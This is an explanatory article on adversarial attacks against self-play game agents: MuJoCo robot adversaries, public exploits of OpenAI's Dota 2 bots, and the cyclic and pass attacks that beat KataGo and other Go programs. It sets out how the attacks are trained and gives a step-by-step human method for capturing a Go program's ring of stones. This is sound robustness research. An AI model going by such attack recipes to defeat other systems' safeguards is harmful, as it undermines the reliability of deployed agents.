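The masked runner does worse against a normal opponent, as expected, since it can't see its opponent. But it wins 99% of games against the adversary. This shows that the runner already had the motor skills to win and that the adversary doesn't physically stop it. The ordinary runner loses because of how it reacts to what it sees. An ideal reasoner would never be worse off for having more information, because it could ignore whatever was unhelpful, but the runner evidently hadn't learned when to do so.

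In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained an adversary by Gleave's method and then hid the runner's position from it. Its win rate fell only from 56% to 48%, while a normal blocker's fell from 38% to 1%. A blocker has to see the runner to intercept it, so this is further evidence that the adversary wins by something closer to a fixed routine than to interception.

Another possible explanation is that the victims had overfitted to the one partner they trained with, like the laser-tag agents of Lanctot and colleagues, which played badly with agents they hadn't trained with. Gleave and colleagues reply that their victims beat a range of opponents.

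One guess about why the attack works is that adversaries win by finding unusual combinations of the numbers that describe their joint positions to the victim. The victim sees 24 of these numbers for a humanoid opponent but only 15 for an ant, so adversaries should win less often as ants. They did win much less often in Sumo Ants, but Gleave acknowledged to Filan that an ant is also harder to topple, because it has four legs and a low centre of mass. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the guess. Filan suggested having an ant adversary wrestle a humanoid victim, which would help separate the two explanations, but the team had used only victims that OpenAI had already trained, and OpenAI hadn't trained any for mixed matches.

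Finally, the researchers recorded the activations of the victims' networks (the values of their internal units) during games against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model of which combinations were typical. They then used the model to estimate how probable the activations from games against other opponents were. Games against the adversary produced the least probable activations. Games against other normal opponents mostly produced activations almost as typical as those used to fit the model, although in Sumo Humans they were as unusual as those from games against an opponent moving at random.

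The adversary pushes the victim's network into unfamiliar states, but unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the defeats. The victim's activations were only slightly more probable against a random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random opponent hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. The activation analysis describes what happens inside the victim, but the masked runner is much better evidence about the cause.

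### Stronger attacks on the same robots

Later researchers attacked the same games with improved methods. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported an attack whose training varied less and depended less on the starting state. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the adversary's goal to maximizing its own expected reward minus the victim's. They did this because both players lose points for a draw in Bansal's reward scheme, so raising one player's score does not always lower the other's. Bui and colleagues kept this goal and added an imitator, a second network that learns to copy the victim and predicts its next action for the adversary.

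Bui and colleagues compared all three methods over 1,000 games. These are the percentages that each opponent won against the original victims:

| Game | Normal opponent | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | Method of Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 |
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 89 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 72 |
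| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

In this comparison, the original attack won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, down from the 86% that Gleave and colleagues had reported. Guo and colleagues also reran it and got 52%. Part of the difference may be that Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries. The attack still wins more often than a normal blocker, but a single training run would probably not usually reach 86%. There was also only one victim in that game.

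In Sumo Humans, the earlier attack won 22% of the time, while the improved method won 72% against the same kind of victim. The earlier attack's low win rate was therefore at least partly due to its own weakness, and is not good evidence that the wrestlers were robust.

Against the ants, however, the newer attacks almost never won, though they avoided defeat in about 80% of games. Guo and colleagues found that their adversary had learned to jump to the ground, because under the original rules a player that falls without contact gets a draw. This exploits the game's rules rather than a misjudgment by the victim, so it does not count as a blind spot.

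Guo and colleagues also repeated the masking test with their own attack. Blindfolding the victim raised its rate of avoiding defeat from 26% to 98% in You Shall Not Pass and from 14% to 94% in Kick and Defend, which supports the original explanation for both games. The rate rose only from 53% to 67% in Sumo Humans, and from 86% to 87% in Sumo Ants. The test works less well in Sumo, since a wrestler that cannot see its opponent will struggle to push it over. Still, there is little evidence that the kneeling adversary wins in the same way as the one on the floor, and it may just be difficult to knock down.

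### Repairing the runner

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the victim, that is, to continue its training with the adversary as its opponent. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal opponents. Training against both kinds of opponent did less damage, and the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

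They then froze the repaired runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they could also beat the original runner. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without touching it.

The adversary's switch to tripping is encouraging for the defence, since tripping could bring down even a runner with good judgement. Gleave and colleagues take it as a sign that fine-tuning protects against attacks that rely on confusion, and they suggest scaling it up by training against a growing and more varied population of opponents. But this was one round of fine-tuning on one victim, and a third or fourth adversary might have found another way to confuse the runner.

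In later experiments, retraining seemed to do somewhat less harm to normal play, but it did not seem to protect against a wider range of attacks. Guo and colleagues retrained the runner on a mixture of adversarial and normal games. It then won 93% of games against their adversary, and its win rate against a normal blocker fell only from 60% to 59%. Bui and colleagues tested whether retraining against one method of attack also protects against another. A runner retrained against Gleave's attack won only 46% of games against Bui's adversary, compared with 88% for a runner retrained against Bui's method. The success of retraining seems to depend heavily on the quality of the attack used for it.

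### Equilibrium and transitivity

Replacing only the blocker raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 86%, which could not have happened if the runner and the normal blocker had been at a Nash equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues therefore conclude that the victim and its self-play opponent were not at a global equilibrium, though they may have been at a local one.

We can turn this into a rough estimate of exploitability. The runner and blocker have different tasks, so the value of the game is unknown, and a perfect blocker could win 86% of games against a perfect runner. But suppose each player has both a runner and a blocker, and the players swap roles after every game. The game is then symmetric, so its value is 0.5. Against the normal pair, an opponent with the normal runner and the adversarial blocker wins 53% of games as runner and 86% as blocker, or 69.5% on average. The normal pair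 therefore has an exploitability of at least about 0.2 out of a possible 0.5.

Gleave told Filan that he expected the problem to be common among networks trained by self-play, wherever an opponent can create enough different observations. These robots were nowhere near expert human level, but he thought the networks in much stronger programs would have the problem too. He expected tree search to make attacks much harder.

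More surprisingly, the games contain cycles, even though soccer and sumo seem transitive because professionals reliably beat amateurs. Using the win rates from the masking test, we can build three players that beat one another in a circle. The ordinary player uses the normal runner and normal blocker. The floor player replaces the normal blocker with the adversary, and the blindfolded player replaces the normal runner with the masked one. If they swap roles after every game, the floor player beats the ordinary player in 69.5% of games, the ordinary player beats the blindfolded player in 65.5%, and the blindfolded player beats the floor player in 73%.

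None of the three is the best, as in rock-paper-scissors. Gleave and colleagues urge caution with methods that assume transitivity, such as self-play, and recommend more general methods where practical.

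## What did the public matches in Dota 2 show?

The MuJoCo robots were far below expert human level, so their defeats are weak evidence about agents that can beat professionals. OpenAI, which had trained those robots, also built self-play agents for the video game Dota 2 and twice invited the public to try to beat them.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, with bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy base called the Ancient. Three paths, or lanes, connect the bases, with defensive towers along the way. Weak computer-controlled fighters, called creeps, constantly walk from each side towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Players collect gold and experience to make their heroes stronger. Players see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings.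 A game lasts about 45 minutes.

### The one-against-one bot

In August 2017 OpenAI presented a bot for the one-on-one version of the game, which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes the bot as trained from scratch by self-play, without imitating humans or using tree search. Within a week it beat the leading professionals Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL 6–0, and the former world champion Dendi 2–0, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). SumaiL also won two of three games against the previous day's version, so the bot had only just overtaken him.

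Earlier that week, the professional Pajkatt had won a game against the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. This item gains charges when enemies use abilities nearby, and its owner can spend them to heal. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight that it seemed to be winning, then healed himself. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. OpenAI limited the bot to a few dozen approved sets of items, none of which included an early wand, so no copy could have tried the trick in self-play.

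OpenAI fixed this by adding Pajkatt's items to the approved list and continuing training. A few days later, SumaiL noticed that the bot was using its attacks from outside its opponent's sight, which stops the wand from gaining charges. OpenAI's developers hadn't known about that rule. The fix seems to have worked well because self-play could now discover both the trick and an answer to it. In the MuJoCo experiments, by contrast, the researchers fixed the runner by training it against one adversary.

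OpenAI then set up the bot at a public event, where people played over 1,000 games and tried to win by any means possible. They found three kinds of exploit:

- **Drawing away creeps.** A player attracted the bot's creeps just as they appeared, deep in its territory, and made them chase the player around the map. Repeating this produced a train of dozens of creeps that were no longer defending the lane, and eventually the bot's tower fell.
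- **An early speed advantage.** Two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to turn the head start into a second one.
- **A very early kill.** Some players killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five "razes", bursts of magical damage, in quick succession.

The razes took a lot of skill. OpenAI says that several players with matchmaking ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 managed it, when 58% of players were below 3,000. Winning this way may be closer to outplaying the bot than to exploiting a misjudgement. Drawing away creeps is a much better example of a blind spot, because the player wins by running around the map while the bot fails to deal with a slow and fairly obvious threat. OpenAI doesn't report how often each method worked.

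OpenAI expected the three problems to be fixable in much the same way as Pajkatt's. This is plausible for the speed items, which training could include. It is less obvious for the tactic of drawing creeps away, since copies of the bot could presumably have used it throughout training. The bot earned rewards for winning, but also for things like keeping its health and landing the final blow on creeps, so leading creeps on a long chase would have seemed to bring little reward until the tower fell.

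A broader fix was to vary the training conditions. OpenAI (2018) reports that its first one-on-one agent beat other bots but became confused against humans. The developers then randomised properties such as health, speed and starting level in the training games, and the agent began to beat people. When one tester later found a way to beat it consistently, they increased the randomisation and he started to lose. This shows only that his old approach stopped working, and OpenAI does not say how long he looked for another.

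### Training OpenAI Five

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game, with a copy of the same neural network controlling each hero. It trained with PPO, the algorithm used for the MuJoCo agents, and did not look ahead with tree search during play. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were included to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor but forgets how to handle other opponents.

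The system chose among the older versions by giving each a score q, with the probability p of choosing a version proportional to e^q. If the current agent beat version i, that version's score changed as follows:

q_i ← q_i − η / (N p_i)

Here N is the number of old versions and η is a constant, set to 0.01. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by p_i compensates for the extra chances to lose points that versions get when they are chosen more often. On average, a version's score therefore falls in proportion to how often the current agent beats it, so the agent keeps playing the versions it still struggles against and gradually stops playing the rest.

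This guards against cycles more carefully than always playing the latest copy. Berner and colleagues compare it to fictitious play, although the agent they used was the latest network, not an average over the whole history. The old opponents all came from the same training run, so the scoring rule could not introduce a strategy that none of them had tried.

The developers randomised the heroes on each team, their items and their starting strength to widen the range of situations in training. At one stage the agents always moved as a group of five in a single lane, so the developers began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. A later test suggested that this measure may not have been necessary.

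OpenAI Five played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items and abilities its heroes acquired, which items they kept ready for use, and what the courier (a unit that delivers items) did. A weakness in the system may therefore come from one of these rules rather than from self-play.

### From defeats to the world champions

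Berner and colleagues list the major matches against strong human players. These are the results from August 2018 onwards:

| Date | Opponent | Won by OpenAI Five | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese all-star team | 0 | 1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
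| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

The Dota 2 system's defeats in 2018 are poor evidence of blind spots. In the game it lost on 5 August, the audience had deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reports that the system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, so it had hardly misjudged its position. The other four defeats that month were all against professionals. Two came in private games against Team Secret. The other two came at The International, the game's main tournament, against paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and a team of Chinese stars with average career winnings of about $1 million. OpenAI did not blame the tournament losses on a recent change to the courier rules, and thought the system needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripted parts,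 so it may not have been good enough yet.

OpenAI kept training OpenAI Five, for a total of about 45,000 years of simulated play, and it won all 12 of the listed games after that August. The last two were against OG, the reigning world champions. Irpan (2019) notes in *OpenAI Finals* that OG was only around 11th in one ranking by then, but says this hardly matters because OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams. "Superhuman" seems fair for ordinary play in the restricted game, though a dozen games is a small sample.

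After the match, OG's captain N0tail said his team would win at least one game out of five, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. He thought the system had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision (which parts of the map each side can see). Irpan predicted that somebody would find a simple trick for beating the system once it was open to the public, much as people had with the one-against-one bot.

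### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five in an event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) said beforehand that it wanted to learn how exploitable the system was. During the event, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave a reporter for Vice's *We Will Win* two more specific questions: whether top teams could learn to beat the system consistently, and whether people could find exploits that let even low-ranked teams win.

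Berner and colleagues count 3,193 teams and 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of these games, or 99.4%, and lost 42 to 29 different teams. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and the 42 losses are about 1% of the remaining 4,117. People tended to quit when they were losing, sometimes as soon as they saw an unfavourable selection of heroes, so most of the abandoned games were probably genuine wins. The loss rate was between 0.6% and 1%, depending on how many abandoned games we include.

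Neither percentage is a good measure of exploitability, which depends on the most damaging opponent, not the average one. Most teams that played were presumably much weaker than OG and had no special plan. A team that could win every time would barely affect the total if it played only a few games.

Press accounts suggest there may have been such a team. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team won ten games, and Player.One's *Open AI Five 99.4 winrate vs humans Dota 2* calls this a streak and says a player called "ainodehna" led the team. Berner and colleagues don't mention it. If the ten wins were consecutive, they were unlikely to be luck. Even a team that wins 74% of its games has about a 5% chance of winning a given run of ten. The 74% estimate is generous to the humans because this was the best streak of the whole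 event, and none of these sources gives the team's complete record. Still, the team's chance of winning a game must have been far better than 1%.

The press and the paper disagree about how many teams won:

- Player.One counts 22 winning teams, against the 29 of Berner and colleagues.
- WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* gives 42, which seems to confuse teams with games.
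- Engadget says that three other teams won three games in a row. Together with the ten-win team, they would account for 19 of the 42 wins, leaving 23 for the paper's other 25 teams, which is impossible.
- GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* says that 115 people were on winning teams. That is enough for 23 separate teams of five, so the paper's 29 may include line-ups that shared players.

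GamesBeat also pairs the 99.4% win rate with 4,075 wins. That count excludes abandoned games, and the correct win rate without them is 99.0%. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they make it risky to rely heavily on the exact distribution of wins.

### Refusing to fight

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* gives the most detailed account of how the ten-win team played. The team relied on split-pushing, which means attacking along different lanes while avoiding a battle between the full teams. It also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they could reach the human base, which made the base difficult to break into because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and run away. They also bought items that do extra damage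 to buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed because OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

Vice separately reported that other players had found OpenAI Five weak against split-pushing. Brockman told Vice that the winners gradually built up resources and never gave the system a fair fight.

The training history makes this weakness quite believable. Berner and colleagues say that early versions favoured large group fights and fell far behind if the enemy avoided them. Later versions learned to gather resources when they were losing, but the final agent still relied heavily on group fights. It trained against copies of itself that also favoured fighting, so it would rarely have faced an opponent that refused to fight for most of an hour.

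Some of the trouble may have come from the hand-written rules instead. Players usually deal with invisible heroes by buying consumable items that reveal them, but a script controlled OpenAI Five's purchases and stopped buying consumables after a certain point in the game. Brockman acknowledged that the scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training would not change, though he listed invisibility among the things the system could still learn to handle. Without a version that made its own purchases, we can't tell how much the script contributed.

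### A blind spot or strong opponents?

The main evidence for a learnable weakness is that one team won repeatedly with the same method against a system that had beaten the world champions days earlier. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so every team faced the same frozen agent and could reuse whatever worked. The MuJoCo adversaries had the same advantage. The Swedish player Wagamama recognised it during the event, telling others that the bots were locked while humans were still learning.

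The players also needed little experience against OpenAI Five. All of the Arena's games, including cooperative ones in which people played alongside it, amounted to 10.7 years of play, about 0.02% of the 45,000 years in its training. But this comparison understates the experience the exploit required, because the winners had already practiced Dota for years, while a MuJoCo adversary starts with no experience.

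The winners' skill is the main reason for doubt. GamesBeat reported that their average rating was 6,500 and that 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank. OpenAI had placed 5,500 at the 99th percentile the year before. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first team to win, after 459 games. Split-pushing is also a normal tactic that strong Dota teams use against each other, and it must be hard to keep up for 45 minutes against an opponent with excellent reactions.

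The results show no sign of an exploit that anybody could copy. Players shared weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, so if the method had been an easy trick, we would expect human results to improve sharply as word spread. When Vice reported on the event, OpenAI Five had lost 9 of 1,932 games, with one of those losses under investigation. It lost 33 of the remaining 5,325, so its loss rate rose only from about 0.5% to 0.6%. Weaker players may have joined later and hidden some of the improvement.

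The answer to Brockman's first question seems to be yes, for at least one team, but his second question got no positive answer. He told GamesBeat that no one had found the kind of easy-to-execute exploit that affects human-programmed bots. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the results support him, since OpenAI Five lost about 1% of its completed games to the public. *Diversity is Strength* (2023), a paper about training football agents, therefore overstates the problem when it cites players who thought that OpenAI Five varied its play too little and says this made its weaknesses "easily exploitable" by humans.

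A cycle of results would be stronger evidence of a blind spot. OpenAI Five beat OG, and the ten-win team beat OpenAI Five, so a win for OG over that team would complete the cycle. No account of the Arena reports such a match. Even if OG did win, the cycle might reflect preparation, since OG had only two games against the system, while Arena players had four days and each other's notes. This would not rule out a blind spot, because an adversary in training also prepares for one opponent. But the cycle would be much less surprising than one in which a novice beats the player who beat the champion.

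The Arena also didn't show whether OpenAI Five's weaknesses could be fixed, because OpenAI retired it from competition afterwards. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computation. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, a large gain in strength, but only against an agent trained in much the same way. Berner and colleagues report no matches between Rerun and human teams, so we don't know whether it would have coped better with an opponent that refused to fight.

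## What happened when superhuman Go programs were attacked?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described an adversary that beat KataGo by getting it to end the game too early. The result was open to dispute because the win depended on how computers score Go and the attack failed once KataGo searched a little more. The 2023 version of the paper changed "professional-level" in the title to "superhuman" and added a much more damaging attack, in which the adversary captures a huge group of KataGo's stones even when KataGo searches thoroughly.

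### Training against a frozen KataGo

The researchers call their method victim-play. The adversary repeatedly plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and improves through the same loop of search and network updates as AlphaZero. It can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its parameters. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

The adversary trains only on positions from its own turns. In self-play, the agent plays both sides, so both sides' moves are useful examples. In victim-play, KataGo makes half the moves, and learning from them would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo.

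The adversary's tree search also has to change, because an ordinary search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searching program does. Suppose a plan fails if KataGo makes one particular capture, to which KataGo's network gives a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would find the capture and drop the plan. In a search that draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, the plan would work about 98 times in 100.

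The sampling version of the search does this. On KataGo's turns, it draws a reply at random from the probabilities in KataGo's policy network. On the adversary's turns, it follows the usual rule and explores the move with the highest value of

V + α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimated result after the move, and p is the probability the adversary's policy network assigns to the move. n is how much the search has explored the move, N is how much it has explored the current position, and α sets the weight on moves it has hardly tried. The counts and averages exclude positions where KataGo is to move (unless the game is over), because the adversary's network never trains on them.

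Sampling from the policy network predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it searches. A recursive version of the adversary's search instead runs a new search for KataGo at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This is more accurate but takes far more computation. If the adversary used 600 visits per move and gave the simulated KataGo 4,096 each time, one move could take about 2.5 million visits. Wang and colleagues trained with the sampling version and used the recursive one mainly to see how much the sampling version's inaccuracy mattered.

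The adversary's network starts with random parameters, so at first it loses almost every game. The same problem may have stalled the attack by Timbers and colleagues on a chess agent. KataGo's training code helps because it also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so the adversary can learn even from a lost game.

The researchers also trained the adversary against easier opponents first. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, and the adversary moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. For the attack on KataGo with search, this curriculum had 28 stages. It began with a small early network, worked up to the latest one, and then raised that network's search from 1 visit per move to 131,072. The adversary's network stayed small throughout, and evaluating it takes about a forty-eighth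 as much arithmetic as evaluating KataGo's latest network.

### Getting KataGo to pass

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard for computer Go, players then score a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in an area that touches only their own colour.

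The first adversary takes a small territory in one corner and leaves KataGo the rest of the board. It then scatters a few stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture them and win by a huge margin. Instead, KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty areas that still touch enemy stones.

This attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which Wang and colleagues place at about the level of a weak human professional. Training the attack took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation they estimate was used to train KataGo.

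They then examined KataGo's estimates after its last move in 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. In every game, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86 points. The adversary's network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, and the adversary actually won 98.8% of the games. A neural network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions accurately, but KataGo's hadn't, presumably because they almost never came up in self-play.

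Earlier versions of KataGo were even easier to exploit. One network from partway through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The latest network lost 45% of its games as Black to a script that played random moves around the edge of the board.

A small amount of search fixed most of this. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 15.3% when KataGo had 8 visits per move. The recursive search raised it to 87.8%, but still won only 8% of games at 16 visits. (The 2022 paper had reported a more durable attack, which won 54% of games at 64 visits when the adversary used 4,096.) The pass attack is therefore weak evidence about superhuman play.

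### The dispute over scoring

When people play Go, they agree at the end which stones are dead, meaning that their owner couldn't save them from capture, and remove them before counting. By that convention, KataGo wins the games it lost to the pass attack. KataGo also has optional settings for playing people, including one that encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over. Some critics therefore suspected that this setting was making KataGo pass, and that the adversary was exploiting a technicality.

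Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched these settings off. KataGo trained under many rule sets, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. These games used a variant of Tromp-Taylor rules that was at least as common in training as any other rule set, although KataGo's developer estimated its share at no more than 10% or 20%. KataGo therefore lost under rules it had trained on and was configured to use.

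This answers the objection that KataGo was playing by the wrong rules, but it doesn't show that the flaw is deep. A program that builds a winning position and then stops too early has trouble finishing games, which most Go players would not call a failure to understand Go.

The researchers responded more convincingly when they blocked the trick and attacked again. They changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside territory that would stay safe even if it passed for the rest of the game. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, which confirms that KataGo had been losing because it passed.

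The patch also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. In one such position, ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, but patched KataGo isn't allowed to pass, so it plays into the standoff and loses by 25.5. One adversary learned to set up these positions and beat patched KataGo consistently, but lost to the unpatched version. The researchers therefore had to test any new attack on both versions to make sure it wasn't only exploiting the patch.

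### Capturing a ring of stones

The next adversary was trained from scratch against patched KataGo. Early on it beat only weak networks, and a Go expert on the team could not identify any method in its play. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the latest network without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, but it still lost nearly every game when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search. From about 270 million steps, it mostly used the cyclic attack, capturing a whole ring of KataGo's stones. It started winning consistently against KataGo with substantial search only after almost 500 million steps.

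The table gives the results for the finished adversaries against KataGo's latest network.

| Attack | Version of KataGo | KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | unpatched | none | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | patched | none | 1,048 | 100% |
| Cyclic | unpatched | none | 1,000 | 100% |
| Cyclic | patched | 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | unpatched | 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |

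The cyclic attack worked slightly better against unpatched KataGo, so it doesn't depend on the ban on passing. It still won most games at far higher visit counts.

Training the cyclic adversary took over a hundred times as much computation as training the pass adversary, and about 14% as much as training KataGo itself. Most of that computation went to running KataGo's searches near the end of the curriculum. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so much of the later training was refinement. The 14% and 7.6% figures are probably a little high, because the estimate of KataGo's training computation is a lower bound.

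The adversary beats KataGo only on boards of 12×12 and larger, where it has room for the ring and builds it.

### A game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, explains a typical game in *Game analysis*, published by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors work. Patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move.

The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human would also have a large advantage in that position. On move 20 the adversary begins to build a small square of stones in one quarter of the board. The square looks dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly plays close to the edge, which leaves KataGo dominant in the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

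At move 74 the adversary starts using its dead-looking stones. KataGo's stones form a closed loop around them, and over the next hundred or so moves the adversary surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could still save its stones with any of several simple moves, and Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might find one, but KataGo plays elsewhere. After the adversary's move 189, KataGo can no longer save the loop. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and KataGo loses by 83.5 points.

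Wang and colleagues found that in games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game. It then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

Sometimes KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swings back and forth before a group is captured. In another game reported by FAR AI, unpatched KataGo had 4,096 visits and estimated its chance at 91% on move 248 and below 1% on move 250. The estimate was back above 99% by move 254, fell below 1% again on move 266, returned to 99% on move 268, and dropped below 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move. KataGo's search evidently detected the danger some of the time, but its evaluation of the group was too unstable to guide its play.

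The adversary makes mistakes too. In all ten of its losses that the team examined, it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or a turn later but let KataGo escape, partly because its search modeled KataGo as playing without search and therefore not defending.

### Winning without being good at Go

The adversary lost to the novice Tony Wang. It also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It seems weak in Pelrine's commentary too, where it is losing badly until KataGo fails to make an obvious defensive move.

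Some weak programs also resist the attack. Versions of the adversary that beat KataGo's latest network did poorly against a small network from early in KataGo's training. The team's expert noticed that this small network makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happen to save the group under attack. Greater skill is a disadvantage here, because the latest network doesn't spend moves defending stones it evaluates as safe.

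Extra search doesn't help the adversary much either. Its win rate against 4,096-visit KataGo was highest when the adversary used 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits brought no improvement. If it were winning through general skill, we would expect it to benefit from looking further ahead.

Pelrine then learned the method by studying the adversary's games, and used it without computer help during play. *Human games* reports that he beat KataGo when it was set to 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally have no chance. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available on its server at the time. In the other game he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

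He then gave the same bot a head start of 3, 5 and finally 9 extra stones, and still won. A top human player with nine extra stones would beat practically anyone, human or computer. Nobody could give a superhuman program that advantage and win by playing better Go, so this result is very hard to explain except as a blind spot.

Wang and colleagues summarise Pelrine's method as follows:

1. Place a group of stones that the program will want to surround.
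2. Let the program surround it, or lure it into doing so, until its stones form a ring.
3. Surround the ring from outside.
4. Make the capture certain before the program starts to defend.

The human player also has to hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. Although a beginner could avoid the program's mistake, exploiting it by hand takes expert skill. Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, which the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares to an international master in chess. The post warns readers that they probably couldn't do it themselves.

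It also took an algorithm to discover the method. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis over the next few years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. Ordinary use, even by thousands of people, was evidently a poor way to find the method.

### Other Go programs

The researchers also ran the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Both programs had large search budgets (40,000 visits and 80,000 simulations per move, respectively). These win rates are low, but the best human players would almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still choosing its moves as though its opponent were KataGo.

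Despite those low rates, human players have shown that the other programs are vulnerable too. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move, and he won 6 of 9 games when it used 4,096. Other people have since used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. People can adjust when a program plays an unexpected move, but this adversary had trained only against KataGo.

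David Wu, who created KataGo, checked more directly by giving Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo particular positions containing rings. All three misjudged them very badly, as KataGo did. He thinks an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win consistently, and that the transfer rates are low mostly because no adversary was trained that way.

All these programs combine self-play with tree search and a similar kind of neural network, so their shared vulnerability doesn't show which of the three is responsible. It does rule out a simple bug in KataGo's code.

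### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind had already attacked a Go agent as well as their chess agent. Their exploiter also used the victim's network to generate the victim's replies in its search. In their 2020 paper, the exploiter learned to beat the Go agent at every amount of search they gave it, but took longer when the agent searched more.

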